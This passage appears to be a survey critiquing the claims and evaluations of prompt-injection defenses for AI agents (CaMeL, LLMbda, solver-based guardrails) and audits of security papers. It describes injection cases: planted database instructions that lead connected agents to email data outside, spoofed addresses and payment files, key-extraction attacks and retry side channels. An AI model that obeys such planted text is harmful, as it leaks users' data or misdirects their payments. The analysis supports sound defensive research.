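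One form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which makes an experimental result seem more authoritative without supporting it. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little relevance to the algorithm he was proposing. Another example is the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used method for training neural networks. It contains a convergence theorem for convex problems, although it is mainly about non-convex ones. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam's strong practical results still held, so the theorem had not been supporting them.

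### CaMeL: security by design, without a soundness theorem

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is one of the best-known out-of-band defenses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing the contents of emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads those contents and extracts values from them, such as a name or an address, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

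The interpreter also attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) checks the arguments and their capabilities and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a shared channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: read the channel, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send the message. An attacker who has posted in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model writes the program before the agent reads the post. He can still trick the quarantined model into returning his own address as Bob's. Preventing that requires a policy, which can block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source.

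*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the first half of this protection as control-flow integrity, which requires the agent's tool calls to follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but can't add new ones. The second half, control over the data that enters each call, depends on the policies the operator writes.

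CaMeL's guarantee does not cover false content. If a user asks the agent to pay the person named in a file, and an attacker has changed the name, the agent will follow a legitimate plan and pay the wrong person. The CaMeL paper places this case outside its threat model.

In tests by CaMeL's designers on AgentDojo, the agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. The paper's abstract describes the 77% as solved "with provable security", but the paper has no theorem that the interpreter enforces its rules. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out this absence and note that CaMeL's designers called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. The argument for control-flow integrity is simple enough to be convincing without a formal proof, since the planning model never reads the attacker's text.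 The missing theorem matters more for data tracking, which is more error-prone.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. It doesn't mark the variable when the program skips that branch, even though the unchanged value reveals the same information. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s.

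The other leak is a side channel, a route by which information escapes outside the program's intended outputs. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that runs outside the interpreter that tracks secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts may reveal all of it. Error messages also influence later attempts. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge this and censor the messages to limit the effect, but without a formal guarantee.

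Both leaks occur because the code doesn't match the intended rules. Garby and colleagues demonstrate them with short programs. An attacker can't write CaMeL's programs directly, so the leaks are evidence of a gap in the guarantee rather than of easy attacks. Using Python makes such gaps harder to rule out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the system to companies, lists dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect itself) as features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

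Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in deployment when agents that each run it are connected. They connected three such agents, without data policies, and asked the first to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The second agent fetched the records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, and the first passed the resulting summary to the third as part of a request. The third agent's planning model treats requests as trusted, so it read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address, even though every agent had followed its own rules. CaMeL still gave substantial protection. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks on groups of such agents succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Adding a separate channel for untrusted data brought the measured rate to 0.0%.

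### LLMbda: a proof about the code that runs

Garby and colleagues responded to CaMeL's gaps by building LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in it carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a form of noninterference, a property security researchers have studied since the 1980s. In its simplest form, noninterference means that changing inputs an observer isn't allowed to see never changes what the observer does see.

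The same idea covers prompt injection if the "observer" sees only trusted values. If the property holds, the trusted part of the agent's results is the same for two mailboxes that differ only in the text of an attacker's email. Since language models choose their words partly at random, "the same" has to mean that each result has the same probability. The proof also has to allow for runs that never finish, including runs that a policy stops.

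To state the property, let *C₀* and *C₁* be two conversations and *e₀* and *e₁* two programs, and write ∼ₘ between things that look identical to an observer at level *m*. Let *μ₀* and *μ₁* be the probabilities of each final result, as that observer sees it, when the two programs run. Their sum can be less than one, the remainder being the probability that the run does not finish. The theorem is

$$C_0\sim_m C_1\ \text{ and }\ e_0\sim_m e_1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu_0\smile\mu_1,$$

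where the symbol on the right means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible:

$$\mu_0\smile\mu_1\iff \exists\,\omega:\ \mu_0\le\omega,\ \ \mu_1\le\omega,\ \ \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

Suppose the possible results are "yes" and "no". Probabilities of 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" are compatible with 0.5 and 0.4, because the missing 0.1 could be unfinished runs that would have ended in "no". They aren't compatible with 0.6 and 0.4, because any *ω* at least as large as both would need 0.6 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which adds up to more than one. If both programs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, their statistical distance is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, so an attacker who can often keep a run from finishing may still learn or influence something.

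Garby and colleagues checked this theorem in Lean for every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. They also proved that the interpreter, which is written in Lean, produces results with the probabilities that the mathematical model assigns. CaMeL has no such link between model and code. Some parts remain outside the proof. The function that contacts the language model over the network is unverified, and the mathematical model treats tools and data sources as part of the program. The developer must also label each source correctly and put a check in front of each sensitive tool.

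A more important limit for a banking agent comes from LLMbda's "endorse" instruction, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The instruction exists because some tasks, such as paying an invoice, require acting on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing can't be used to leak secrets, but once a plan endorses a file's contents, the theorem no longer rules out a payment to the attacker. In Randori, the agent they built in LLMbda, the language model that writes the plan decides what to endorse, and it does so before it has seen any untrusted data.

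Randori was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and CaMeL was rerun on the same tasks with its policies off and on. Each of the 16 user tasks was run three times without an attack and three times with each of nine attacks. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not complete.

| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
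| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |

With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks as before. This is a much larger drop than the one from 84% to 77% in the original paper, although the two experiments used different models and sets of tasks. Other work also suggests that such policies reduce task completion. TypeGuard, a system that enforces similar policies through a typed programming language, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

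Garby and colleagues write that Randori matches the utility of CaMeL without policies "within confidence intervals". With only 16 tasks, those intervals are about plus or minus 20 points or more. By the same standard, CaMeL with policies would match CaMeL without them, since 38% plus or minus 27 points overlaps with 67% plus or minus 23. Comparing the systems task by task would be more informative. The data are consistent with the claim that Randori loses little utility, but there are too few tasks to establish it.

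The attack results also don't measure what the theorem adds. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, so separating planning from reading is generally enough to stop it. Garby and colleagues report these pairs separately from the 47 in which enforcement could matter. Both successful attacks on Randori were repeated runs of one pair, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file. Without the "endorse" instruction, the agent blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. The other was counted as a success only because quoted hotel reviews triggered AgentDojo's text match.

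### Guardrails built on logic solvers

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require an agent to submit each action as a structured record. Fixed rules turn the record into a logical formula. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then tests the formula together with the current state and a list of human-written safety axioms. If they conflict, the system blocks the action.

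In their banking example, the state includes the total sent so far, *o*, the daily limit, *ℓ*, and the agent's privilege level, *p*. The axioms are

$$o\le \ell,\qquad \ell\neq 500\Rightarrow p\ge 10.$$

An agent that tries to send 600 as two payments of 300 gets the first through, but the second would raise *o* above 500, so Z3 finds a contradiction. A checker that looked at each payment separately would have missed this. An agent with low privilege can't raise the limit either.

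The main theorem is that if the first state satisfies the axioms, every later state does too. The proof is by induction, and its crucial step uses an assumption called Structured Intent Fidelity. This assumption is that the real action does what the formula describes and has no side effects that the model leaves out. It is stated only inside the proof, although the paragraph that introduces it explains why the proof needs it. Most of the difficulty is in this assumption, as it was in the premise of the worked theorem above.

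The induction also depends on what Z3 checks, which is whether the action, the state and the axioms can all be true together. This check is enough if the formula fixes every relevant fact. But if the formula leaves open whether a recipient is inside the company, Z3 can treat the recipient as inside and let the action pass. A safer test would check whether any possible outcome violates the axioms.

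Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the system proves the absence of violations of the listed axioms "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors". They call the foundation conditional in the abstract and present their experiments as illustrations. The banking test produced no errors with five language models, while a sixth produced no valid runs. In the other test, one model attempted a single 12-round data theft. But the title includes none of these conditions. In the introduction, they cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's work on undecidability, neither of which the proof uses. "Algebraic deadlock", their term for a blocked action, could be replaced with "refusal" without loss. The underlying idea of keeping a running total and enforcing fixed rules on it outside the model is useful.

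*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, Z3, to review what an agent has already done. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts to look up. Ordinary code reads the facts available as structured data, and the language model supplies the rest. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and Z3 checks them. In one example, the user wants a trip for at most $800 with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from March 15, a day before the flight lands. Z3 reliably catches the conflict, which a language model reading the whole record might overlook.

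The solver's proof assumes that the facts it receives are true. If the language model wrongly records that a dish contains no allergen, Z3 will prove that the order satisfies the allergy rule. Zhou and colleagues say that their system "produces mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic scores", but they report accuracy between 64% and 97%, depending on the benchmark and agent. They trace the remaining errors mainly to the steps in which a language model interprets the request or the record. The guarantee covers the logic that connects the facts. This is a real contribution, because the system was more accurate than a language model judging alone in all 21 comparisons in the main experiment.

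That accuracy measures agreement with a majority vote of three leading models over three rounds, which the researchers call the "God Judge". FormalJudge itself uses one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, in the main experiment. The baselines use it too, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. The standard includes no human judgment, and an error shared by all three models would count as correct.

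In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency" for financial agents. An AI system translates a firm's rules into Lean, which then checks each proposed trade. Rashie names that translation as the system's primary vulnerability, so the certainty applies to the translated rules, not to the ones a regulator wrote. The paper's five-microsecond latency figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a different system, which handles access rules.

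### The Defense Trilemma: an impossibility theorem

Negative theorems need the same scrutiny, because a title announcing that defenses must fail can be as misleading as one announcing that they succeed. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function *D* that rewrites each prompt before a model sees it. Let *f(x)* be a risk score for prompt *x*, with scores below a threshold *τ* counting as safe. They prove that *D* can't have all three of these properties:

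- it is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it is complete, so *f(D(x))* < *τ* for every prompt.

The proof assumes that *f* is also continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means it has no gaps. Some prompt *z* must then score exactly *τ* and have safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it leaves *z* unchanged as well. Because the score of *z* is not below *τ*, the wrapper is not complete.

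The argument is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues checked their results in Lean, in 46 files with about 360 theorems. But the failure it guarantees can be tiny. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its value, and *τ* is 0.5. A wrapper that lowers every number above 0.5 to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged is continuous, changes no safe prompt, and keeps every score at or below 0.5. It is incomplete only because 0.5 does not count as safe. Bhatt and colleagues say that the theorem is harmless if behavior at the threshold is benign. A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but it also assumes that risk rises faster than the wrapper can lower it.

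Real prompts are discrete strings of symbols, and a filter that blocks some strings and passes others need not be continuous. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove instead that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must send two different prompts to the same result. A filter that replaces every harmful prompt with the same harmless text does this by design, so the finite theorem does not rule it out.

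The paper lists many defenses that its theorems don't cover, including blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, changes to training and human review. Yet its introduction uses classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the wrappers it studies, and its subtitle is about why prompt injection wrappers fail, with no mention of continuity. A reader who skips the list of exceptions will think the result is far broader than it is.

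The experiments add little support. In the three live tests that the paper presents as validation, the "defense" was a function that changes nothing, so prompts that were unsafe before it were necessarily unsafe after it, and the agreement in 66 of 66 cases follows from the definitions. Another test used a wrapper that did change prompts, and the three cases that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did. But the theorem requires a wrapper that leaves safe prompts where they are, and this one moved all 82 points on the researchers' map of prompts. In a further series, a discontinuous wrapper with enough reach left no unsafe points, which is consistent with the theorem and shows how much the result depends on the wrapper being continuous.

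### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued about similar problems for two decades. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, examined several typical security proofs. In some cases they found convincing informal reasons to reject the conclusions that the formal language suggested, and in others the formalism agreed with common sense. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to security and frequently leads to "confusing and misleading" papers.

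Much of Koblitz and Menezes's later criticism concerns definitions. *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions even for basic tools such as digital signatures, and concluded that elegant definitions still miss many types of attack. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, their overview of fifteen years of such critiques, lists side channels and the padding of messages in SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, under "inadequate definitions".

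Other cryptographers objected strongly. Oded Goldreich argued in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes's critique rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research in the field. One can accept much of the criticism without giving up proofs. A precise definition of security lets critics identify what it omits, such as side channels, and these omissions are reasons to improve the definition. Koblitz and Menezes's examples count most against treating "provably secure" as a property of a product.

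Defense papers for AI agents rely on assumptions that are less likely to be tested than those of the cryptography in this dispute. Many cryptography papers assume that factoring is hard, and anyone who refuted that assumption would become famous. Structured Intent Fidelity is an assumption used in only one paper, and few people outside it have a reason to test it.

### Which formalisms allow comparison

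It is not a fault in itself for a paper to build its own formalism, with new definitions and notation. LLMbda is a new language with a new definition of security, but Garby and colleagues relate that definition to older ones. They prove that the new definition reduces to standard noninterference when the language model is deterministic, and to exact equality of probabilities when programs always finish. They also found that it essentially coincides with a property Smith and Alpízar proposed earlier. A specialist can therefore compare the guarantee with those of earlier systems.

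CaMeLoT adds a check of CaMeL's plans before they run, and Nikolaou and colleagues write its policies in an established temporal logic. One of them is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_send\_direct\_msg}\Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted}),$$

which means that on every possible path through the plan, at every step, the agent sends a direct message only to a trusted recipient. Someone who has never used CaMeLoT can read this rule, dispute it, or test another system against it with an existing tool.

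Peters-Gill and colleagues named a definition after one product, CaMeL. They call an agent "CaMeL-secure" if it has control-flow integrity and its policy applies to every tool call. But the definition doesn't mention CaMeL's code, so it can apply to other agents and to groups of agents. A system can also fail to meet it, as the group of three individually secure agents did.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* defines a system as secure if it never violates its axioms, but each operator supplies a different list of axioms, which makes comparison much harder. Two guardrails could both meet the definition while one forbids a hundred dangerous actions and the other forbids two. With an empty list, even an agent that executes every instruction it receives would meet the definition.

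## Audits of published papers: how common weak evidence is

Some researchers estimate how common weak evidence is by having readers check each paper in a sample against a fixed list of faults. Few items on these lists test for overclaims.

### Two earlier audits in computer security

In *Benchmarking Crimes*, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) audited 50 papers that propose defenses for ordinary software. They included every paper that met their criteria from the 2010 and 2015 editions of four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS). They use "crime" as a deliberate exaggeration for a mistake in measuring or reporting results, and they found no evidence of deliberate cheating. Two readers independently checked each paper for 22 kinds of mistake. They disagreed about 8 papers, mostly over the extent of a mistake both had noticed.

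The average paper contained five crimes, counting cases where it gave too little information to tell, and only one paper contained none. In 80% of the papers, readers could not tell how much the measurements varied from run to run. Of the papers that could have used a full benchmark suite, 69% used only part of one without properly justifying the choice.

Most of the 22 crimes concern how much a defense slows a computer down, not whether it stops attacks. For example, a program whose running time rises from 5 to 20 seconds has slowed by 300%, but dividing the increase by the new time instead of the old one gives 75%. The crime closest to an overclaim is claiming a contribution without testing it. Six of the 16 papers from 2010 did this, and none of the 34 from 2015 did. This was the only crime whose frequency changed by a statistically significant amount. In both years, crimes occurred in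 about 30% of the cases where they could have.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the same four conferences over ten years. The researchers chose papers that apply machine learning to problems such as malware detection, selecting them as representative examples, not at random. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten "pitfalls" and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt, and a third person helped settle disputes. Before discussion, agreement between reviewers was 0.832, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

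Each of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues audited had at least three pitfalls. The most common, found in 90% of the papers, was sampling bias, meaning that the data don't represent the real problem. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, such as one that ignores attackers who try to evade the learned detector. The papers discussed only 22% of their pitfalls. Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 of the authors, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, but on average they agreed with only 63% of the audit's findings.

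The same team tested how much a pitfall can matter. They trained DREBIN, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and it found 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it found 85%. The address of Google Play was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognize the store. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one, so a paper that reported only accuracy would have hidden most of the problem.

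### Chasing Shadows: 72 papers on language models and security

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit for language models. Arp and Quiring worked on both audits, so the two share some of the same judgments about what counts as a fault. The team searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2023 and 2024 at the same four security conferences and at four software engineering conferences. From over 1,000 candidates, they kept 72 papers that study the security or safety of language models or use them for a security task.

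Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers. Two of them independently rated each paper on nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. A larger group settled 25 of the 648 ratings. The table combines the labels "present", "partly present" and "likely present". "Likely present" means the reviewers thought the pitfall probable but had no direct proof. The last column gives the reviewers' agreement before discussion, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

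| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The exact model version or settings are missing | 62 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Data leakage | The model may have trained on test material | 47 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend results to models they did not test | 34 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long and the model sees only part | 24 | 10 | 0.39 |
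| Prompt sensitivity | Authors use one fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checked internet training data for tampering | 20 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels data and nobody checks it | 15 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Model collapse | The model trains on text from language models | at least 10 | 0 | 0.43 |

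Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and papers averaged about 3.6 pitfalls when likely cases are included. Authors discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls in their papers. The audit has two small inconsistencies, neither of which changes the overall findings. Evertz and colleagues report a mean agreement of 0.55, but the nine values they list average 0.50. They also put data leakage at 65% of papers in one place and 57% in another.

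### Which pitfalls matter for defenses

Several of the nine pitfalls can distort the results of a defense paper. A team commits the surrogate fallacy if it tests a filter for an email agent on one small open model and concludes that the filter protects language models in general. If a language model labels each attack as a success or failure and nobody checks a sample of the labels, the attack success rate includes the model's mistakes. A classifier will look better than it is if it was trained on the test attacks or has learned phrases that recur in the benchmark. The coders also marked down robustness tests that give the model only a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant", because a better prompt might have made the undefended model harder to attack.

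*Chasing Shadows* lists nine pitfalls but omits the weakness most specific to defense papers, which is testing only against fixed attacks. A paper could avoid all nine without testing its defense against an attacker who knew about it. Arp and colleagues' list partly covers this weakness through the threat model.

Evertz and colleagues don't report a separate figure for defenses. The closest groups are 24 papers on the security of language models and 14 on the safety of generative AI, both of which include attacks as well as defenses. Coders found a pitfall fully present in 19.9% of their ratings for the first group and 19.8% for the second. The other 34 papers, on topics such as finding and repairing software flaws, averaged about 21.6%. Papers about securing models were therefore about as prone to these pitfalls as papers that use models for security work.

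### How much the pitfalls change results

Evertz and colleagues ran four case studies to see whether the pitfalls affect results. The one most relevant to defenses concerns model ambiguity. They gave various models a secret key and instructions to protect it, then tried to extract it 1,000 times from each model, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of the attempts and another in 16.1%. A team that unknowingly tested its undefended system on the more vulnerable version and its defended system on the other could report that an ineffective defense cut leaks from 16% to 5%.

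Open models varied even more. Distributors often compress a model by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. With 4-bit compression, CodeLlama leaked the key in 15% of attempts in one distributor's version and in 58% in another's. The team also repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper had named its model only as "GPT-4", but three versions of GPT-4 found 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts.

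The case study on data leakage used a small model trained to spot vulnerable code. Adding a fifth of the test examples to its training data raised its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.08 to 0.11. More leakage raised the score further, almost linearly.

The researchers then looked for real leakage in seven commercial and open models. They took 100 programmers' notes and 100 functions from a well-known collection of vulnerable code, gave each model the first half of each, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. This is reassuring about that collection, although a model can benefit from examples it cannot recite. The result also weakens the audit's count of 47 papers with data leakage. In 27 of them, the coders had marked leakage only as likely, often because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The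 vulnerable code in the experiment also came from prominent public projects, yet the researchers found no sign that the models had memorized it.

The other two case studies provide less evidence about the audited papers. For context truncation, the team found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three datasets are longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the limit of some models in the sample. They did not measure how truncation affects detection scores. For model collapse, they retrained a small model on its own output ten times, and its text became steadily less like the original data. The coding rules assign the same pitfall to a paper whose model was trained once on some generated text, but that model is much less likely to decline in this way.

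Evertz and colleagues present the four case studies as illustrations of plausible mechanisms, which is fair. They also call the results "illustrative lower bounds", which their experiments don't support, because an effect measured in one setting could be larger or smaller in any of the 72 papers.

### From a fault to an overclaim

A paper can have a pitfall without overclaiming. Arp and colleagues did not count a pitfall if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. Evertz and colleagues counted pitfalls even when authors openly discussed them, so a paper with modest claims could still add to their totals. Researchers could also name their model version, check their labels and vary their prompts, but still overclaim by saying that their method eliminates prompt injection.

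Of the nine pitfalls in *Chasing Shadows*, only the surrogate fallacy is a kind of overclaim, because the coding rules require authors to have claimed more than they tested. The coders found it fully present in 14 of the 72 papers (19%). They marked another 19 as partly affected, a label that includes vague statements about what "LLMs" can or cannot do. These figures cover only claims about untested models, not claims about untested attacks or settings. Judging whether a sentence overclaims is harder than checking whether a version number is missing, and reviewers agreed less on the surrogate fallacy than on any other pitfall, so these figures are among the least certain in the audit.

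The finding that every paper has at least one fault is less striking than it sounds. In *Benchmarking Crimes*, about 17 of the 22 crimes were applicable to the average paper. If each of 17 faults had only a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the share of papers with at least one would be

$$1-0.9^{17}\approx 83\%.$$

A longer list of faults would push the share of papers with at least one closer to 100%, even if no paper got worse. A single very common fault also raises the share. In *Chasing Shadows*, 62 of the 72 papers had model ambiguity, and one missing detail, such as the version of a hosted model, was enough for a paper to be counted as having this fault. The rates for individual faults are more informative, as is van der Kouwe and colleagues' distinction between high-impact crimes, which averaged 1.7 per paper, and the rest.

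Audits of this kind also depend on what authors write down. Van der Kouwe and colleagues used only the papers themselves, as a reviewer would, so their audit could pass a paper with a bug in its scoring code or fail a sound experiment that was poorly described. Some auditors have run the code instead. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 papers on AI in security, from the same four security conferences between 2013 and 2022. After more than eight person-years of work, they could run 46% of the code and other materials that authors had supplied. Only 20% of the code collections they tested gave the results in the paper. Readers can't confirm the other 80% of results by running the code, but those results aren't necessarily false, since old code often fails because the software around it has changed.

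### Claims to be the state of the art

Authors often call their method the "state of the art", meaning the best so far. According to Oh, the phrase often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. The usual evidence is a higher average score across a set of tasks. Oh's further tests of such leads, mentioned earlier, cover leaderboards for language, vision, speech and other fields.

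Take two models, *A* and *B*, and let *δ* be the amount by which *A* beats *B* on a task, which is negative if *A* loses. If *A* has the better average, its lead passes Oh's tests when it meets three conditions:

- the average of *δ* divided by its standard deviation is above 0.2, so the lead is not tiny compared with its variation;
- *A* wins on more than 60% of the tasks;
- erasing the lead takes the removal of more than 20% of the tasks.

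Oh applied these tests to every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or the top 14 where fewer were available. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a general knowledge benchmark for language models to 75% on a forecasting benchmark, and was below 50% on four of the ten leaderboards. The failure rate also depended on the metric. For the same models and datasets on the forecasting benchmark, it was 62% with average error and 75% with average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses.

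Oh compared models on leaderboards without checking what their authors had said about them, so these figures don't measure how often papers make unsupported claims. Most of the pairs, such as the 12th model and the 17th, are also irrelevant to a claim to be the best. On the general knowledge benchmark, however, failures were most common among the ten best models, where such claims are most likely.

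A defense can pass all three tests and still be weaker than its rival against an attacker who can choose the method. For example, suppose defense *A* stops nine of ten kinds of attack completely but lets through 60% of the tenth, while defense *B* lets through 20% of each. *A* has the lower average attack success rate, 6% against 20%. It wins on nine of the ten kinds, and it would keep its lead until someone removed seven of those nine, so it passes every test. But an attacker who can choose the method will succeed 60% of the time against *A* and 20% of the time against *B*.

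### Agent defenses in 2026

*Chasing Shadows* covers papers from eight conferences, none later than 2024. It leaves out preprints and machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where many researchers publish defenses, and its 2024 cutoff excludes well-known agent defenses such as CaMeL, which appeared in 2025. The literature is also large. *SoK* (2026), a jailbreaking survey whose search ran to August 2026, counts 63 distinct defenses against jailbreaks alone. Papers outside the leading conferences may well have more faults, since fewer reviewers have checked them, but these audits don't show whether they do.

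Few audits cover agent defenses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* comes closest, comparing seven out-of-band defenses, including CaMeL. Its abstract overclaims by saying that "every one of them is validated only on *static* benchmarks". According to the body of the paper, Progent's designers built adaptive attacks against part of their own defense, and other researchers re-tested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. The evidence supports a narrower claim that the paper also makes, that nobody has yet put all of these systems through the same independent adaptive evaluation. Chhabra and colleagues also say that most evaluations of agent defenses are static, but they cite earlier work instead of giving a count.

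Two surveys from 2026 count papers, but they count different things. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security, 18 of them about defenses, by the part of the agent they concern and how long an attack takes to have its effect. One person did the sorting, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Chu found no defenses for 7 of the 28 combinations of agent part and attack duration, but did not rate how well authors tested the defenses that exist.

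Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 studies that attack agents and have released code, data or other materials. Seven of the 22 also test a defense. Most of the studies aimed to demonstrate attacks or build benchmarks, so this count is not a failure rate for defense papers. Baek and colleagues caution that it shows only whether a study ran defense experiments, not whether the attackers adapted or the defenses worked.

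*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot audit of ten AI alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone as a first step toward a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0% to 28%, and even this range assumes that the ten papers are typical of the field. Navaie also uses the result to argue for a new code of research practice, so a second coder would be especially useful.

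Nine of Navaie's ten papers contained a substantive discussion of their limitations, while the papers audited in *Chasing Shadows* discussed only 15.7% of their pitfalls. The two audits used different samples and measured different things. Navaie checked whether a paper discussed limitations at all, and Evertz and colleagues checked whether it mentioned the particular faults they had found. A paper can describe several real limitations and still leave out the one that most weakens its main result.

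## Tests of the benchmarks: what a low attack success rate measures

The audits of published papers checked how authors use benchmarks. Other researchers have tested the benchmarks themselves by running simple defenses on them, repairing their scoring programs, and changing their attacks and tasks. They found that the attack success rate against a defense can be near zero for reasons that have little to do with protection.

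### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A spelling test is a poor test of writing ability even if the teacher marks it perfectly. In a defense paper, the property is usually resistance to the attackers in the threat model, and the test is an attack success rate on a benchmark.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates with survival rates in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, that is a fact about the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors also have to assume that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. Similarly, an attack success rate is a fact about particular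 attacks on a particular system, and the claim that a system is "more secure" needs further support.

They set two conditions for comparing two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates must estimate comparable quantities. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. In AI security, the equivalent mistake is to compare a rate based on one attempt per case with a rate that counts a success if any of several attempts works. The number of attempts can greatly affect the rate. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the attack success rate against the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, was 13% when the attacker could query it 150 times and 34% at the maximum budget.

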